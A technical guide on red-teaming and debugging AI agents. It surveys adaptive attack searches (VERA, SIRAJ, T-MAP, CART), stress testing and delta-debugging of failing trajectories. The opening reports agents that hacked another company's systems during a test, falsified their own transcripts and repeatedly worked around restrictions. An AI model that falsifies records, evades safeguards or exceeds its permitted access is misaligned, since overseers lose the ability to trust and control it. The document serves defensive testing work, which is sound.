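The record may also be incomplete or false. In August 2026, the outside research organisations METR (2026) and Redwood Research published an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company's systems during a test. OpenAI had asked them to examine only one week of events, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators noted gaps in the transcripts, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set in mid-August. The individual actions had no timestamps,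 so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 known ones, according to the LessWrong post *The agents used better integrity primitives than their...*.

The agents had also found ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. Redwood Research reports that roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such falsifications, all on a small scale. Even an exact replay of a falsified transcript reproduces the wrong run, which is a problem for every method in this section. A developer can reduce the risk by having the tools and servers keep their own logs where the agent can't edit them.

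The usual next step is to rebuild the situation in a test environment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this after an internal model repeatedly worked around restrictions. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, and rebuilt a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. It then ran the model there again with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

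OpenAI adds that the model may not repeat the same action in a rebuilt environment, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. It doesn't report how many environments or runs it used, so readers can't calculate an uncertainty interval for the result. Evaluating safeguards that catch actions requires counting how many unwanted actions occurred and how many of those the safeguards caught, because a rebuilt run in which the model behaves well doesn't test them.

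The same caution applies if a shop rebuilds its refund incident and sees no violation in 30 runs. The 10% upper bound on the violation rate holds only for the rebuilt environment. If the reconstruction left out the old approval for the other order, the real agent could still make the forbidden refund in 60% of such conversations.

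## Searching for trajectories that break the requirement

The $240 refund appeared in a single run. If the agent broke the rule in one conversation in a thousand, a tester sampling ordinary conversations would need about 1,000 to expect one violation. A search instead chooses its tests deliberately. It needs a budget, a checker, a stopping rule and a set of things to vary. Most searches also use earlier results to choose the next test.

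### The search space and the budget

A tester can vary four things around the shop's agent:

- the customer's request and its wording;
- what the tools return, such as the staff note that comes back from a lookup;
- the state of the environment, such as whether the database holds an old approval;
- the order of events, such as whether the customer mentions an approval before or after the agent looks up the order.

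The number of combinations of these choices grows quickly. For example, ten requests, six tool results, five database states and the 24 possible orders of four events give 7,200 tests. Running each test 30 times to estimate its failure rate would take 216,000 runs.

The tester also has to decide which of these things an outsider could influence. A customer can write any message, but can't edit the agent's instructions, so a search that edits them will report violations that no customer could cause.

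Budgets usually count runs, but some runs use far more tokens than others. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial and open-source agents. The median run used 155,000 input tokens and 11 tool calls, while the longest 5% used at least 789,000 input tokens. The models that write the tests and judge the results also use tokens. A comparison that counts only the agent's runs therefore favours methods that use many tokens to plan each run.

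### Listing tool-call patterns in advance

The simplest systematic search uses no feedback at all. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, present SafeAudit, which works from a description of the agent's tools:

1. A language model lists 25 workflows, each a chain of about three to five tool calls with a point at which it could go wrong.
2. The model turns each workflow into 20 concrete tests with different users and business settings.
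3. The agent runs all 500 tests, and a judge marks the unsafe ones. The search then stops.

Many of these failures happen without an attacker. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward a financial report to the billing head. The contact search returns two people, and the agent sends the report to the first, who is an outside contractor.

Chen and colleagues used these tests to find out what existing safety benchmarks miss. They had a model turn each benchmark case into a rule beginning "MUST" or "MUST NOT", then reduced the rules to between 7 and 20 per environment. They added these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and measured the share of new tests that stayed unsafe after the last rule, which they call the uncovered rate.

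For an agent running on GPT-4o-mini with health-care tools, the uncovered rate was 69.6% when workflows were listed first and 20.2% when a model wrote 500 tests directly from the agent's description. Listing workflows gave the higher rate in all 36 combinations of agent and environment, though the size of the gap depends partly on the judge. For email tools, it was 25 percentage points with the main judge and 12 with GPT-4.1. Stronger agents had much lower rates, with GPT-5 between 6.6% and 13.4% in five environments.

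The uncovered rate can be high even when the benchmark has a relevant rule, because the agent may have been given the rule and ignored it. This would help explain why the rate falls so far with a stronger model. Chen and colleagues report that the rate rises as they add tests, and they interpret this as growing coverage. But the rate is a share of the tests, so adding tests wouldn't raise it by itself. The later tests in their pool may have been harder.

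### Combining risks, attack methods and environments

Feng and colleagues' system, VERA, builds tests by combining kinds of harm, attack methods and environments such as email or banking. A language model compiles lists of 124 harms, 77 methods and 30 environments from about 800 research papers. From the 286,440 possible combinations, VERA samples ten environments for each pairing of a harm with a method, then drops combinations that the environment can't support. This left 39,078 distinct goals, of which Feng and colleagues turned 1,600 into runnable tests. Each test has a starting state and a program that checks whether the harm occurred.

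In the second stage, another language model, the control agent, plays the user. After each turn, it chooses its next message based on the tested agent's reply, tool calls and any changes to the environment. The control agent rephrases the request if the tested agent refuses, and divides the task differently if the tested agent uses an unexpected tool. The run ends after ten turns, or earlier if the harm has occurred or further turns seem pointless.

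Feng and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes with several underlying models. When the control agent could change only the user's messages, the attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs on average, ranging from 82.8% for OpenClaw to 95.2% for Claude Code. When the control agent could also alter tool results, the average rose to 93.9%, although the rate for Claude Code fell slightly.

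It is unclear how much of this success comes from adapting, because the paper doesn't test fixed messages on the same 1,600 goals. Feng and colleagues put the gain at 20 percentage points by comparing the 90.6% with a 70.5% success rate in runs without an attack, but success in those runs means completing a harmless task, so the two rates aren't comparable. The attack figures may also be slightly too low, because VERA runs the checking program only when the control agent claims success. If the control agent overlooks a violation, the run counts as safe.

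### Refining a test from the trajectory it produced

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison that VERA lacks. Its system first creates seed tests by having a model propose six specific harms for each category of risk and write five tests for each harm. The model sees its earlier tests for the same harm so that it can vary the sequence of tools or the source of danger.

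The agent then runs each seed test. If the agent refuses, a second model reads the trajectory, works out why the attempt failed, chooses a strategy from a library and rewrites the test. The prompt instructs this model to preserve the intended harm, the sequence of tools and the intent of the request. These constraints keep the search on the intended failure, much as the "same failure" criterion does during shortening. The search stops at the first success or after three rewrites.

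Zhou and colleagues tested the rewriting model under three conditions that differed only in what it could read, with three attempts per test in each. The percentages below cover the seed tests that the agent initially refused, averaged over agents running on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and o4-mini.

| What the rewriting model could read | Refused tests that later succeeded |
|---|---|
| Only the seed test | 39.2% |
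| Its earlier versions, and the fact that they had failed | 44.9% |
| Its earlier versions and the agent's trajectories | 51.2% |

Reading the trajectories therefore added about six percentage points. Extra tries can't explain the gain, because the number of attempts was the same. But the gain is modest compared with the success rate of the unmodified seed tests. The published rates imply that about half of them succeeded against GPT-5-mini without rewriting.

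The rewriting model can also be small. Zhou and colleagues trained one with 8 billion parameters on successful rewrites by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Against GPT-5-mini, the small model succeeded on 49.7% of refused tests, compared with 45.6% for DeepSeek-R1, and wrote a third as many tokens.

### Evolving a varied collection of attacks

*T-MAP* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that can apply lessons from one kind of harm to another, which isn't possible when refining one test at a time. The search keeps a grid of 64 cells, one for each pairing of eight kinds of harm with eight styles of attack. Each cell holds the best prompt so far and the trajectory it produced.

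In each round, the search picks a cell with a successful prompt as the parent and any cell at random as the target. One model explains why the parent's prompt worked and the target's did not, and another uses the explanation to write a new prompt for the target cell. The search also records how often each tool call succeeded when it followed another, so the new prompt can avoid sequences that tend to produce errors. The agent runs the prompt, and a judge places the result on a four-level scale: refusal, error, partial harm or complete harm. The new prompt replaces the target's if it reaches a higher level, or if it reaches the same level and the judge prefers its trajectory. The search stops after 100 rounds of three prompts each.

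*T-MAP* compares this procedure with four simpler ones on agents running on GPT-5-mini. It averages the results over five sets of tools, which cover code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system.

| Search | Cells whose best prompt caused the complete harm | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated prompts without feedback | 10.0% | 6.0 |
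| Refinement within each cell | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Evolution without reading trajectories | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 21.8 |

The last two rows again show the value of trajectories. In a separate test, removing the record of tool sequences lowered the share of complete harms from 58.4% to 45.7% and nearly doubled the share of runs that ended in errors. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, both wrote and judged the attacks, which is a weakness. Its ratings correlated at 0.83 with those of human annotators on a sample of 96 trajectories. This is good agreement, but individual cells could still be wrong.

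### Spending the budget where failures turn up

A search over many kinds of risk has to divide its runs between risks that have already produced failures and risks it has hardly tested. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use a standard method for this, called Thompson sampling. For each risk category r, the search draws a random guess at the failure rate:

θ_r ~ Beta(f_r + 1, n_r − f_r + 1)

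Here n_r is the number of tests so far in that category and f_r is the number that failed. The Beta distribution assigns probabilities to values between 0 and 1, and it narrows as results accumulate. The search tests the category with the highest guess.

Suppose false claims of approval have produced 10 failures in 20 tests, and splitting a refund into small parts has produced 1 in 20. The guesses for these two categories average 50% and 9%. The guess for a category with no tests yet is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%, so it exceeds the guess for split refunds 91% of the time and the guess for false claims half the time. Untested categories therefore still get tested, and a category in which the agent keeps passing gradually loses its share of the budget.

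CART first tests every category once. After that, every fourth test adapts a case from an existing benchmark, and in the other rounds CART chooses the category by Thompson sampling. Each new test must also differ from recent ones in features such as setting, language or role, because otherwise the search might keep sending near copies of its first success. The search stops after a fixed number of rounds, 3,200 for tool-using agents. The tools were mock versions that recorded calls without carrying them out.

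Zhang and colleagues compared CART with static replay, which sends the stored benchmark prompts unchanged and uses the same judge. The models they tested included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Every model with a static baseline had a higher failure rate and a higher average risk score under CART. Rewriting the prompts may not explain the whole difference, because CART also selected cases by risk, while static replay took them in dataset order.

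### Looking for the likeliest failure

None of these five methods estimates how likely its tests are to occur in ordinary use. A search that counts only failures may find a bizarre chain of events that no customer will ever produce. Engineers who test aircraft have the same problem, because they can almost always crash a simulated aircraft if the weather and the other pilots' actions are strange enough.

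Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely path to a failure. They treat everything random in the environment, such as wind or the movements of other aircraft, as a series of disturbances. The task is to choose the disturbances x₁, ..., x_T that

maximise log p(x₁ | s₁) + ... + log p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in a failure.

Here s_t is the state of the simulation at step t, and p(x_t | s_t) is the probability of disturbance x_t in that state. The method assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent, so their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add.

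For the shop, compare two ways of reaching the forbidden refund:

- An old approval for another order is in the history (probability 10%), the customer claims an approval (5%), and the agent then breaks the rule (60%). The joint probability is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.003.
- Two staff notes are garbled in a way that swaps their order numbers (0.1% each), and the agent then always breaks the rule. The joint probability is 0.001 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.000001.

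A search that ranked tests by failure rate would choose the garbled notes, which make the agent fail 100% of the time, over the false claim, which does so 60% of the time. Adaptive stress testing compares the natural logarithms of the two failures' probabilities, −5.8 for the false claim and −13.8 for the garbled notes, and chooses the false claim because that failure is 3,000 times as likely. The agent's own choice has to count as a disturbance here because a language model samples its actions, whereas in Lee and colleagues' formulation the tested system's action follows from what it has observed.

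Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and runs most of its simulations on promising branches while still trying less-explored ones. One version only needs to control the simulator's random numbers, so it can test a system without access to its internal state. They applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. Later work extended the approach to other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search, and found them more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) shows a predicted turn that runs about three nautical miles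 past its intended end.

The paper's differential version runs two systems side by side and looks for likely situations where only one of them fails. After a model update, a shop could use it to look for refunds that the old agent handled correctly but the new one gets wrong.

Applying the method to language-model agents raises three difficulties. First, the tester needs probabilities. A shop could estimate them from past conversations, but any exact wording is extremely rare, so the tester has to count broad events such as "the customer claims an approval". Second, an attacker doesn't behave like an average customer and may choose the garbled notes because they always work. For deliberate attacks, the tester needs a model of what attackers can do, or a search that ignores likelihood. Third, the likeliest single path may account for only a small part of the total risk if thousands of rarer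 paths lead to the same failure.

### Comparing yield and coverage

The success percentages in this section can't be ranked against each other, because they count different things.

| System | What the percentage counts | Tries behind each counted result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAudit | Tests still unsafe after the benchmark's rules | One test, rerun as rules are added | Other ways of writing tests |
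| VERA | Runs in which the planned harm occurred | One run of up to ten turns | Harmless tasks only |
| SIRAJ | Initially refused tests that later succeeded | Up to three rewrites | Rewriting with less feedback |
| T-MAP | Cells whose best prompt caused complete harm | About five prompts | Four simpler searches |
| CART | Tests that the judge marked as failures | One test | Static replay |

Counting distinct violations per run is fairer. According to the figures in *T-MAP*, its search found about 7 distinct successful tool sequences per 100 prompts, compared with about 4 for evolution without trajectories. The two methods without feedback both found about 2, so for them findings increased only in proportion to the number of prompts.

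Much of a test set's advantage in coverage can come from its size alone. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 28.4 different tool sequences for each combination of agent and risk category, compared with 5.8 for a static benchmark. But they had generated 1,920 tests, and the benchmark had only 429. When they cut their set to 429, the average fell to 6.6. These averages describe the tests as written and don't measure how many of the sequences led to violations.

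In Chen and colleagues' comparison, SafeAudit had a higher uncovered rate than SIRAJ in 31 of 36 combinations of agent and environment. Their description of the SIRAJ baseline mentions only writing tests from risk categories, not rewriting those tests based on trajectories. The result therefore suggests that listing workflows is a better way to start a search, but not that it can replace feedback.

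An alternative that takes little work is to reorder an existing set of tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) selects inputs that differ as much as possible from those already tried. On 46 prompt templates (prompts with slots for different inputs), this found more failures within a limited budget. The study did not test agents that act over many steps.

Static sets remain useful for comparing agents because each agent faces the same tests. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that adaptive selection gives each model a different series of tests, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce. A tester can search adaptively, then add the violations to a static set for testing future versions.

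It is unclear whether these searches do better than people, because none of the five studies gave human testers the same agents and budget. *T-MAP* and Zhou and colleagues used human annotators only to check the judge's verdicts. A fair trial would give people and programs the same number of runs and the same checker, and count distinct violations using criteria fixed in advance. Public contests, in which many people attack the same agents, could supply the human data, but only if the organisers also record unsuccessful attempts, because the number of violations depends on how many people entered and how long they tried.

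### Why the hit rate is not the failure rate

An adaptive search concentrates on situations where the agent fails, so the failure rate it records depends on the search as well as the agent. Suppose that 1% of refund requests come with both the old approval and the customer's false claim, and that the agent breaks the rule in 60% of these cases and 5% of all others. In ordinary use, its failure rate is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 5%, or about 5.6%. A search that discovers the combination and spends 80% of its runs on it will record a failure rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5%, or 49%, for the same agent.

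Zhang and colleagues likewise note that CART's results describe the failures the search found, not how common those failures are in deployment. To estimate that rate, the tester needs to know how often the agent fails in each situation and how often that situation arises with real customers. The search doesn't reliably provide either number, but it does identify situations worth measuring.

Even for a single test, the search's own result is a poor estimate of its failure rate. If 100 tests each have a true failure rate of 5% and the tester runs each one once, about five will fail. A search that keeps only those five will record a 100% failure rate for each, though each will fail only 5% of the time when run again. Repeated tries have a similar effect. A cell in T-MAP's grid receives about five prompts, and five independent attempts with a 5% chance each give a 23% chance of at least one success.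 Rerunning each test and excluding the original hit from the count avoids both problems.

Hit rates are also unreliable for comparing two agents, even with the same search budget for both, because the search may have found a good line of attack early for one and late for the other. Running the violations found on one agent against the other is also biased, because the search selected them for working on the first. A better comparison is to pool the violations found on both agents and run them all on each.

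### How the search affects later shortening

A tester who plans to shorten the violations may want the search to prefer short ones from the start. One way is to subtract a length penalty from each test's score, but this can make the search drop a more reliable failure because it is longer. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 per event. The refund failure with eight preceding events and a 60% failure rate scores 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44. If the agent also breaks the rule in 90% of runs in which a customer builds up trust over 30 events, that test scores 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, so the search drops it.

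A fixed length limit also rules out longer failures. VERA can't find a failure that needs more than ten turns, and SafeAudit limits its chains to five tool calls. Searching without a length penalty and shortening the failures afterwards is safer. If long runs use up too much of the budget, the tester can reserve part of it for them, or store short and long violations separately, as T-MAP does with different kinds of harm. Adaptive stress testing favors short runs less strongly. Each unlikely event lowers the score, but a routine step with a probability near 1 barely lowers it, so a long, ordinary conversation can still score well.

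The search method also determines what a tester can delete from a failing trajectory. VERA's control agent keeps talking after a refusal, so its trajectories can contain several failed approaches before the one that worked. Some of these are irrelevant, while others may have helped the final approach succeed, and reading the transcript won't reliably show which. T-MAP changes only the opening prompt. Deleting that whole prompt would remove the task, so the tester has to shorten the text inside it.

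A search's stored history helps the tester find which parts of a test matter. When SIRAJ rewrites a refused test and the new version succeeds, the parts that changed are natural candidates. CART also records the source of each test and the features it changed. As with a repair, the tester should run both versions repeatedly before relying on the difference.

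## Shortening a failing trajectory by deletion

After confirming a violation, a tester can use ddmin to find which events are necessary for the failure. ddmin deletes large blocks of events before small ones.

We assume for now that a shortened history either always leads to the failure or never does. In the refund case, this means the agent makes the forbidden payment whenever events 3 and 6 are both in the history, and only then. Real agents are less consistent, so each test takes several runs.

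### ddmin step by step

A candidate is a selection of the original events in their original order. It "fails" if the agent produces the same failure when continuing from it. The steps below follow Tao and Xue's *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025). The procedure starts with the full list of events, S, and sets the number of parts, n, to 2.

1. Split S into n parts of about equal size and test each part on its own. If a part fails, it becomes the new S. Set n to 2 and repeat this step.
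2. If no part fails, test the complements. A complement is S with one part removed. If a complement fails, it becomes the new S. Lower n by one, but not below 2, and return to step 1.
3. If no complement fails either, double n, up to the number of events in S, and return to step 1.
4. Stop when every part is a single event and no part or complement fails.

On the eight events of the refund run, the procedure needs these tests:

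| Test | n | Candidate | Events kept | Fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Part | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No |
| 2 | 2 | Part | 5, 6, 7, 8 | No |
| 3 | 4 | Part | 1, 2 | No |
| 4 | 4 | Part | 3, 4 | No |
| 5 | 4 | Part | 5, 6 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Part | 7, 8 | No |
| 7 | 4 | Complement | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes |
| 8 | 3 | Complement | 3, 4, 7, 8 | No |
| 9 | 3 | Complement | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes |
| 10 | 4 | Part | 3 | No |
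| 11 | 4 | Part | 4 | No |
| 12 | 4 | Part | 5 | No |
| 13 | 4 | Part | 6 | No |
| 14 | 4 | Complement | 4, 5, 6 | No |
| 15 | 4 | Complement | 3, 5, 6 | Yes |
| 16 | 3 | Complement | 3, 6 | Yes |

No half or quarter of the run contains both event 3 and event 6, so the first six tests pass. Test 7 leaves out events 1 and 2 and still fails, so ddmin discards them. Test 9 removes events 7 and 8 in the same way, and tests 15 and 16 remove events 4 and 5. Tests 10 and 13 have already shown that neither event 3 nor event 6 is enough alone, so ddmin stops at {3, 6}.

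The table lists each candidate once. After test 7, for example, the parts {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8} come up again, and a program that stores its results can look them up. Without stored results, the procedure would run 28 tests, even if it skipped the complements at n = 2, which are the same two halves. Tao and Xue's example, an eight-line C program whose first and last lines produce the failure, also takes 28 tests, of which 12 are repeats.

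The Fuzzing Book uses a simpler version that tests only complements. It needs 12 tests on the refund run.

### Assumptions and cost

Delta debugging rests on three assumptions. Write F(C) for "candidate C fails".

- Monotonicity: if F(C), then F(D) for every candidate D that contains all the events in C. In other words, adding events never prevents the failure. A reminder of the refund rule that stops the agent from paying would break this assumption.
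- Unambiguity: if F(C) and F(D), then F(C ∩ D), where C ∩ D contains the events that C and D share. Two separate sets of events that can each cause the failure would break it.
- Consistency: every candidate gives a definite yes or no. A history that the agent's software rejects before the agent can act gives neither.

Under these assumptions, a 1-minimal result is also the smallest possible. By unambiguity, the events shared by all failing candidates form a failing candidate, M. If ddmin's result contained an event outside M, deleting that event would leave a candidate that still contained M and so, by monotonicity, still failed. The result would then not be 1-minimal.

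If an assumption is false, ddmin still returns a 1-minimal result, because its last round tries to delete each remaining event separately. But that result may be larger than necessary. Tao and Xue write that 1-minimality ensures the smallest failing subset, but it only guarantees this when the assumptions hold.

The number of tests varies widely. In the best case, a single event causes the failure, so one half always fails and every round halves the run. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, reduced 896 lines of HTML to the one line that crashed a browser. A case like this needs only ten halvings, each taking at most two tests.

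In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of events. This happens when ddmin is deleting one event at a time and only the last deletion it tries in each round succeeds. A run of 40 events would then take more than 800 tests. The Fuzzing Book calls this case pathological, and its example reduces 97 characters to two in 29 tests. If each test of an agent took five minutes, 29 tests would take about two and a half hours, and 800 would take almost three days.

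### A 1-minimal result that is not the smallest

Suppose that in another run of eight events, the forbidden refund has two possible causes. Events 1, 2 and 3 are messages that persuade the agent only when all three are present. Event 8 is a planted staff note that is enough by itself to cause the refund.

ddmin first tests events 1 to 4. They fail, so it discards the other half, including the note. It then removes event 4 and stops at {1, 2, 3} after 13 distinct tests. Deleting any of the three messages makes the failure disappear, so the result is 1-minimal, although {8} is only a third as long.

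The order of the tests determines which cause survives. The complement-only version starts by deleting events 1 to 4 and finds {8} in three tests. But it isn't better in general, because if the note came first and the three messages last, it would return the messages and ddmin would find the note.

To look for a second cause, a tester can delete the surviving events from the original run and test the rest. Here, the run still fails with only events 4 to 8, and running ddmin on them yields {8}. Repeating this until the remainder no longer fails finds causes that share no events. It can miss overlapping causes, because deleting a shared event disables both. The extra search is worthwhile because fixing only the problem with the three messages would leave the agent open to the planted note.

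### What a tester can delete, and what depends on it

An agent's run contains more than messages. A tester can delete:

- Messages from users or staff, either whole or sentence by sentence.
- Tool results. Some software rejects a tool call without a result, so it is often safer to substitute an empty result, such as "no notes found".
- Stored state, such as database records, files and the agent's saved notes. If the tester removes the old approval from the conversation but leaves it in the approval system, the agent can simply look it up again.
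- Instructions, including tool descriptions, except for the refund rule itself.
- The agent's own earlier actions, along with their effects on the environment.

Many of these items depend on one another. Suppose a coding agent creates a file at step 5 and reads it at step 20. If the tester deletes step 5 but keeps the recorded result of step 20, the history shows the agent reading a file that was never created. If the tester instead re-executes the remaining actions, step 20 returns "file not found". The history then matches the environment, but it is missing an action and has a new error message. If the failure disappears, either change could be the reason.

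The simplest solution is to delete both steps together. Alternatively, the tester can require step 5 to stay whenever step 20 does. A program can find many such links by matching names, because a step that uses a file name or order number probably depends on the step that introduced it.

Ignoring dependencies can stop a reduction completely. The Fuzzing Book describes a program that accepts only valid arithmetic and fails on 1 + (2 * 3). Delta debugging tries 20 shorter candidates, but all are invalid, so it deletes nothing. A method that replaces parts of the expression with smaller valid parts reaches (3) in five tests.

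Dependencies can also leave ddmin with a result that is far too long. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an eight-line Python program that ends with the call crash(c). Line 5 sets c to 3, and line 7 overwrites it with a value computed from the earlier lines. ddmin tries single lines from the top, so it reaches line 5 before line 7 and deletes it, because line 7 sets c anyway. The crash then depends on all seven remaining lines, so ddmin can't delete any more. Lines 5 and 8 alone should be enough to cause the crash, and ddmin could have reached that result if it had deleted line 7 first and then the other lines one by one.

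### Deleting related steps as a group

Coding agents often try several fixes before the tests pass, and leftovers from the failed attempts stay in the final code. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) removes these leftovers, keeping a deletion only if the code still passes its tests. In one example, an agent changed 21 lines to fix a memory leak in the Linux kernel, and three of them were enough. Because *TRIM* starts from successful repairs, its results are evidence about deletion methods, not about safety failures.

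TRIM uses the record of the run to decide which edits belong together:

1. It first tries to delete all the edits that the agent made between two test runs, since these usually form one attempted fix.
2. It then groups the surviving edits by file.
3. Finally, it tries each edit separately.

At every level it works backwards from the end of the run, because later edits can depend on earlier ones.

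Mathai and colleagues applied TRIM to repairs of Linux kernel bugs by four coding agents. It shortened the patches (the sets of changed lines) by 17.9 to 32.9% on average, depending on the agent. On the patches of one agent, CrashFixer, they also tried delta debugging, which treats a patch as a plain list of changed blocks. TRIM removed 32.9% and delta debugging 31.5%, but TRIM needed about 2,600 test runs, compared with about 5,200 for delta debugging. At roughly 30 minutes per run, TRIM's grouping of changes saved about 1,300 hours of machine time. The most test runs needed for a single bug were 16 with TRIM and 43 with delta debugging.

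For the shop's agent, the first level might be everything about one order, the second each tool call with its result, and the third single sentences. This should also reduce the number of tests, although the reduction may differ in size from TRIM's. TRIM's tests only run code, whereas the agent has to act again from each shortened history. VERSE, which works on failed agent runs, reports a median reduction from 129 steps to 8.

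### Letting a language model propose the deletions

A language model can read a transcript and suggest what to delete, and one good guess could replace many tests. Mathai and colleagues tried this on the same kernel patches with a Gemini 3 Flash agent. The agent could run the tests itself and had up to six hours and $5.60 for each patch. They counted a result as invalid if, for example, the bug came back or the patch became longer.

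| What the agent received | Invalid results | Reduction in patch length |
|---|---|---|
| The final patch | 3.8–6.8% | 2.1–5.5% |
| The record of the run | 25.5–44.9% | 10.5–13.4% |
| Both | 11.6–17.5% | 2.4–6.4% |

The ranges cover patches from the four coding agents, and an invalid result counts as no reduction. Mathai and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on the CrashFixer patches. There it did better than Gemini when it received the final patch (8.9% against 5.5%), slightly worse when it received the record of the run (9.9% against 10.5%), and better when it received both (9.6% against 2.8%). TRIM removed more in every case.

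The agent submitted invalid patches even though it could have tested them. A separate program should therefore re-run every shortened trajectory the model proposes and reject any that no longer fails. The tester can then start ddmin from the shortest version that still fails. A useless proposal adds only one test.

In *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) use a model to narrow down the text before deleting any of it. They put a unique label, called a semantic marker, around each sentence or paragraph of a prompt and instruct the model to cite the markers of the passages it relies on. They then apply delta debugging only to the cited passages.

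A test of delta debugging at Amazon used a service that compares signed contracts with the data that staff enter from them. The service kept reporting that matching account numbers were different. Its input had 502 marked paragraphs, of which the model cited 21. After 28 runs, delta debugging had reduced these to three: an instruction, a piece of the contract and the matching piece of data. The instruction required 12-digit account numbers to match strictly, so the model treated a number with hyphens as different from the same number without them. The developers corrected the instruction, and the error disappeared.

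Most of the reduction, from 502 paragraphs to 21, came from the model's citations, so the result is only as reliable as those citations. Zhu and colleagues checked this by asking 11 models questions about an invented family. The models answered every question correctly when given only the passages they had cited. With only those passages removed, ten of the 11 were right at most 5% of the time. The exception, Llama 4 Maverick, was right 23.3% of the time because it found a longer route through the family tree. These results support the method for factual questions, but a model that breaks a safety rule may not cite what led it to do so.

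The tests on the 21 paragraphs also differed from ordinary deletion because the full prompt stayed in place. Zhu and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's answer, citing only the passages under test, and let the model finish it. This shows which citations lead to the wrong answer, but a tester would have to run a prompt with only three paragraphs to establish whether it produces the same error.

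Markers need the same caution with agents. An instruction to cite events before each action changes the agent's prompt and may change its behaviour, so the tester should confirm the shortened run with the original prompt.

### Replacing values with simpler ones

Deleting whole events can't simplify an event that has to stay. For example, the customer's claim in event 6 might be one sentence in a 300-word message, and the failure might not need a refund as large as $240. Shrinking tries simpler values in such events.

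A shrinker for whole numbers might try zero, then half the value, three quarters, seven eighths and so on, and start again from the first number that still causes the failure. Suppose the shop's agent pays whatever amount the customer requests. The shrinker reduces the request from $240 to $120, $105, $102 and finally $101, since no smaller whole amount breaks the rule. This suggests the size of the refund matters only because it is above the $100 limit.

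QuickCheck accepts the first simpler value that fails and never goes back to try the others, so it can stop at a local minimum, where no available change produces a simpler failure even though one exists elsewhere.

Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos (2026), in *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)*, measured how close three such tools come to the true minimum. For 167 test tasks based on small programs with planted bugs, they searched exhaustively for the smallest input that reveals each bug. They excluded 24 tasks because the search took too long. For the rest, they counted the edits needed to turn each tool's result into the minimum.

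QuickCheck changes the failing value directly. Hedgehog and Falsify instead change the random choices that produced the value, then build a new value from those choices, so it still follows the rules of the program that generates the tests.

No tool was best in every test. When the generating program built only valid inputs, QuickCheck came closest to the minimum on two kinds of search tree and one of two small programming languages, and Falsify came closest on the other language. QuickCheck was usually the fastest, but Keles and colleagues had adapted the generating programs from ones written for QuickCheck, which may have given it an advantage.

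The amount of shrinking also depended on how the tests were generated. One method generated random inputs and discarded the invalid ones. Large random inputs are rarely valid, so the failures it found were small from the start, and shrinking brought them a median of only 3 to 9 edits closer to the minimum, depending on the program. For methods that built valid inputs directly, the median was 18 to 98 edits.

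For agents, the number of wasted tests in this study matters more than speed, because the tested programs finished almost immediately, while an agent may take minutes. With generators that built valid inputs, 26 to 56% of the simpler values that Hedgehog tried still failed, compared with 5 to 12% for QuickCheck and 2 to 3% for Falsify. Hedgehog's approach may therefore suit agents. The tester would change the choices behind a conversation, such as the customer's request or the order in the database, and rebuild the conversation instead of editing the finished one. But a tool that takes very small steps can keep finding failures while making little progress, so the percentages don't settle whether the approach suits agents.

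### Skipping tests that are unlikely to help

Tao and Xue use monotonicity to reduce the number of tests. If it holds, every subset of a candidate that passed will also pass. In the refund run, each candidate in tests 3 to 6 and 10 to 13 is a subset of one of the two halves that passed at the beginning. Skipping those tests leaves eight instead of 16.

Since monotonicity may not hold, the method skips such a test only with some probability, which rises when results agree with the assumption and falls when they contradict it. In experiments on shortening programs, the method took 59.2% less time than Chisel, an existing tool, and 22.0% less than ProbDD, a probabilistic method. The final programs were also 6.7% and 3.0% smaller, respectively.

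ProbDD estimates the probability p that the failure needs each element. It picks the elements with the lowest probabilities and deletes as many as will maximise the expected reduction:

E(s) = s × (1 − p₁) × ... × (1 − p_s)

Here s is the number of events in the attempted deletion, and the product is the probability that none of them is needed for the failure. If each event has a probability p of 0.3 of being needed, E(s) is 0.70 for one event, 0.98 for two, 1.03 for three and 0.96 for four, so ProbDD tries to delete three. If the failure disappears, at least one of the three was needed, and the probability for each rises to 0.3/(1 − 0.7³), or about 0.46.

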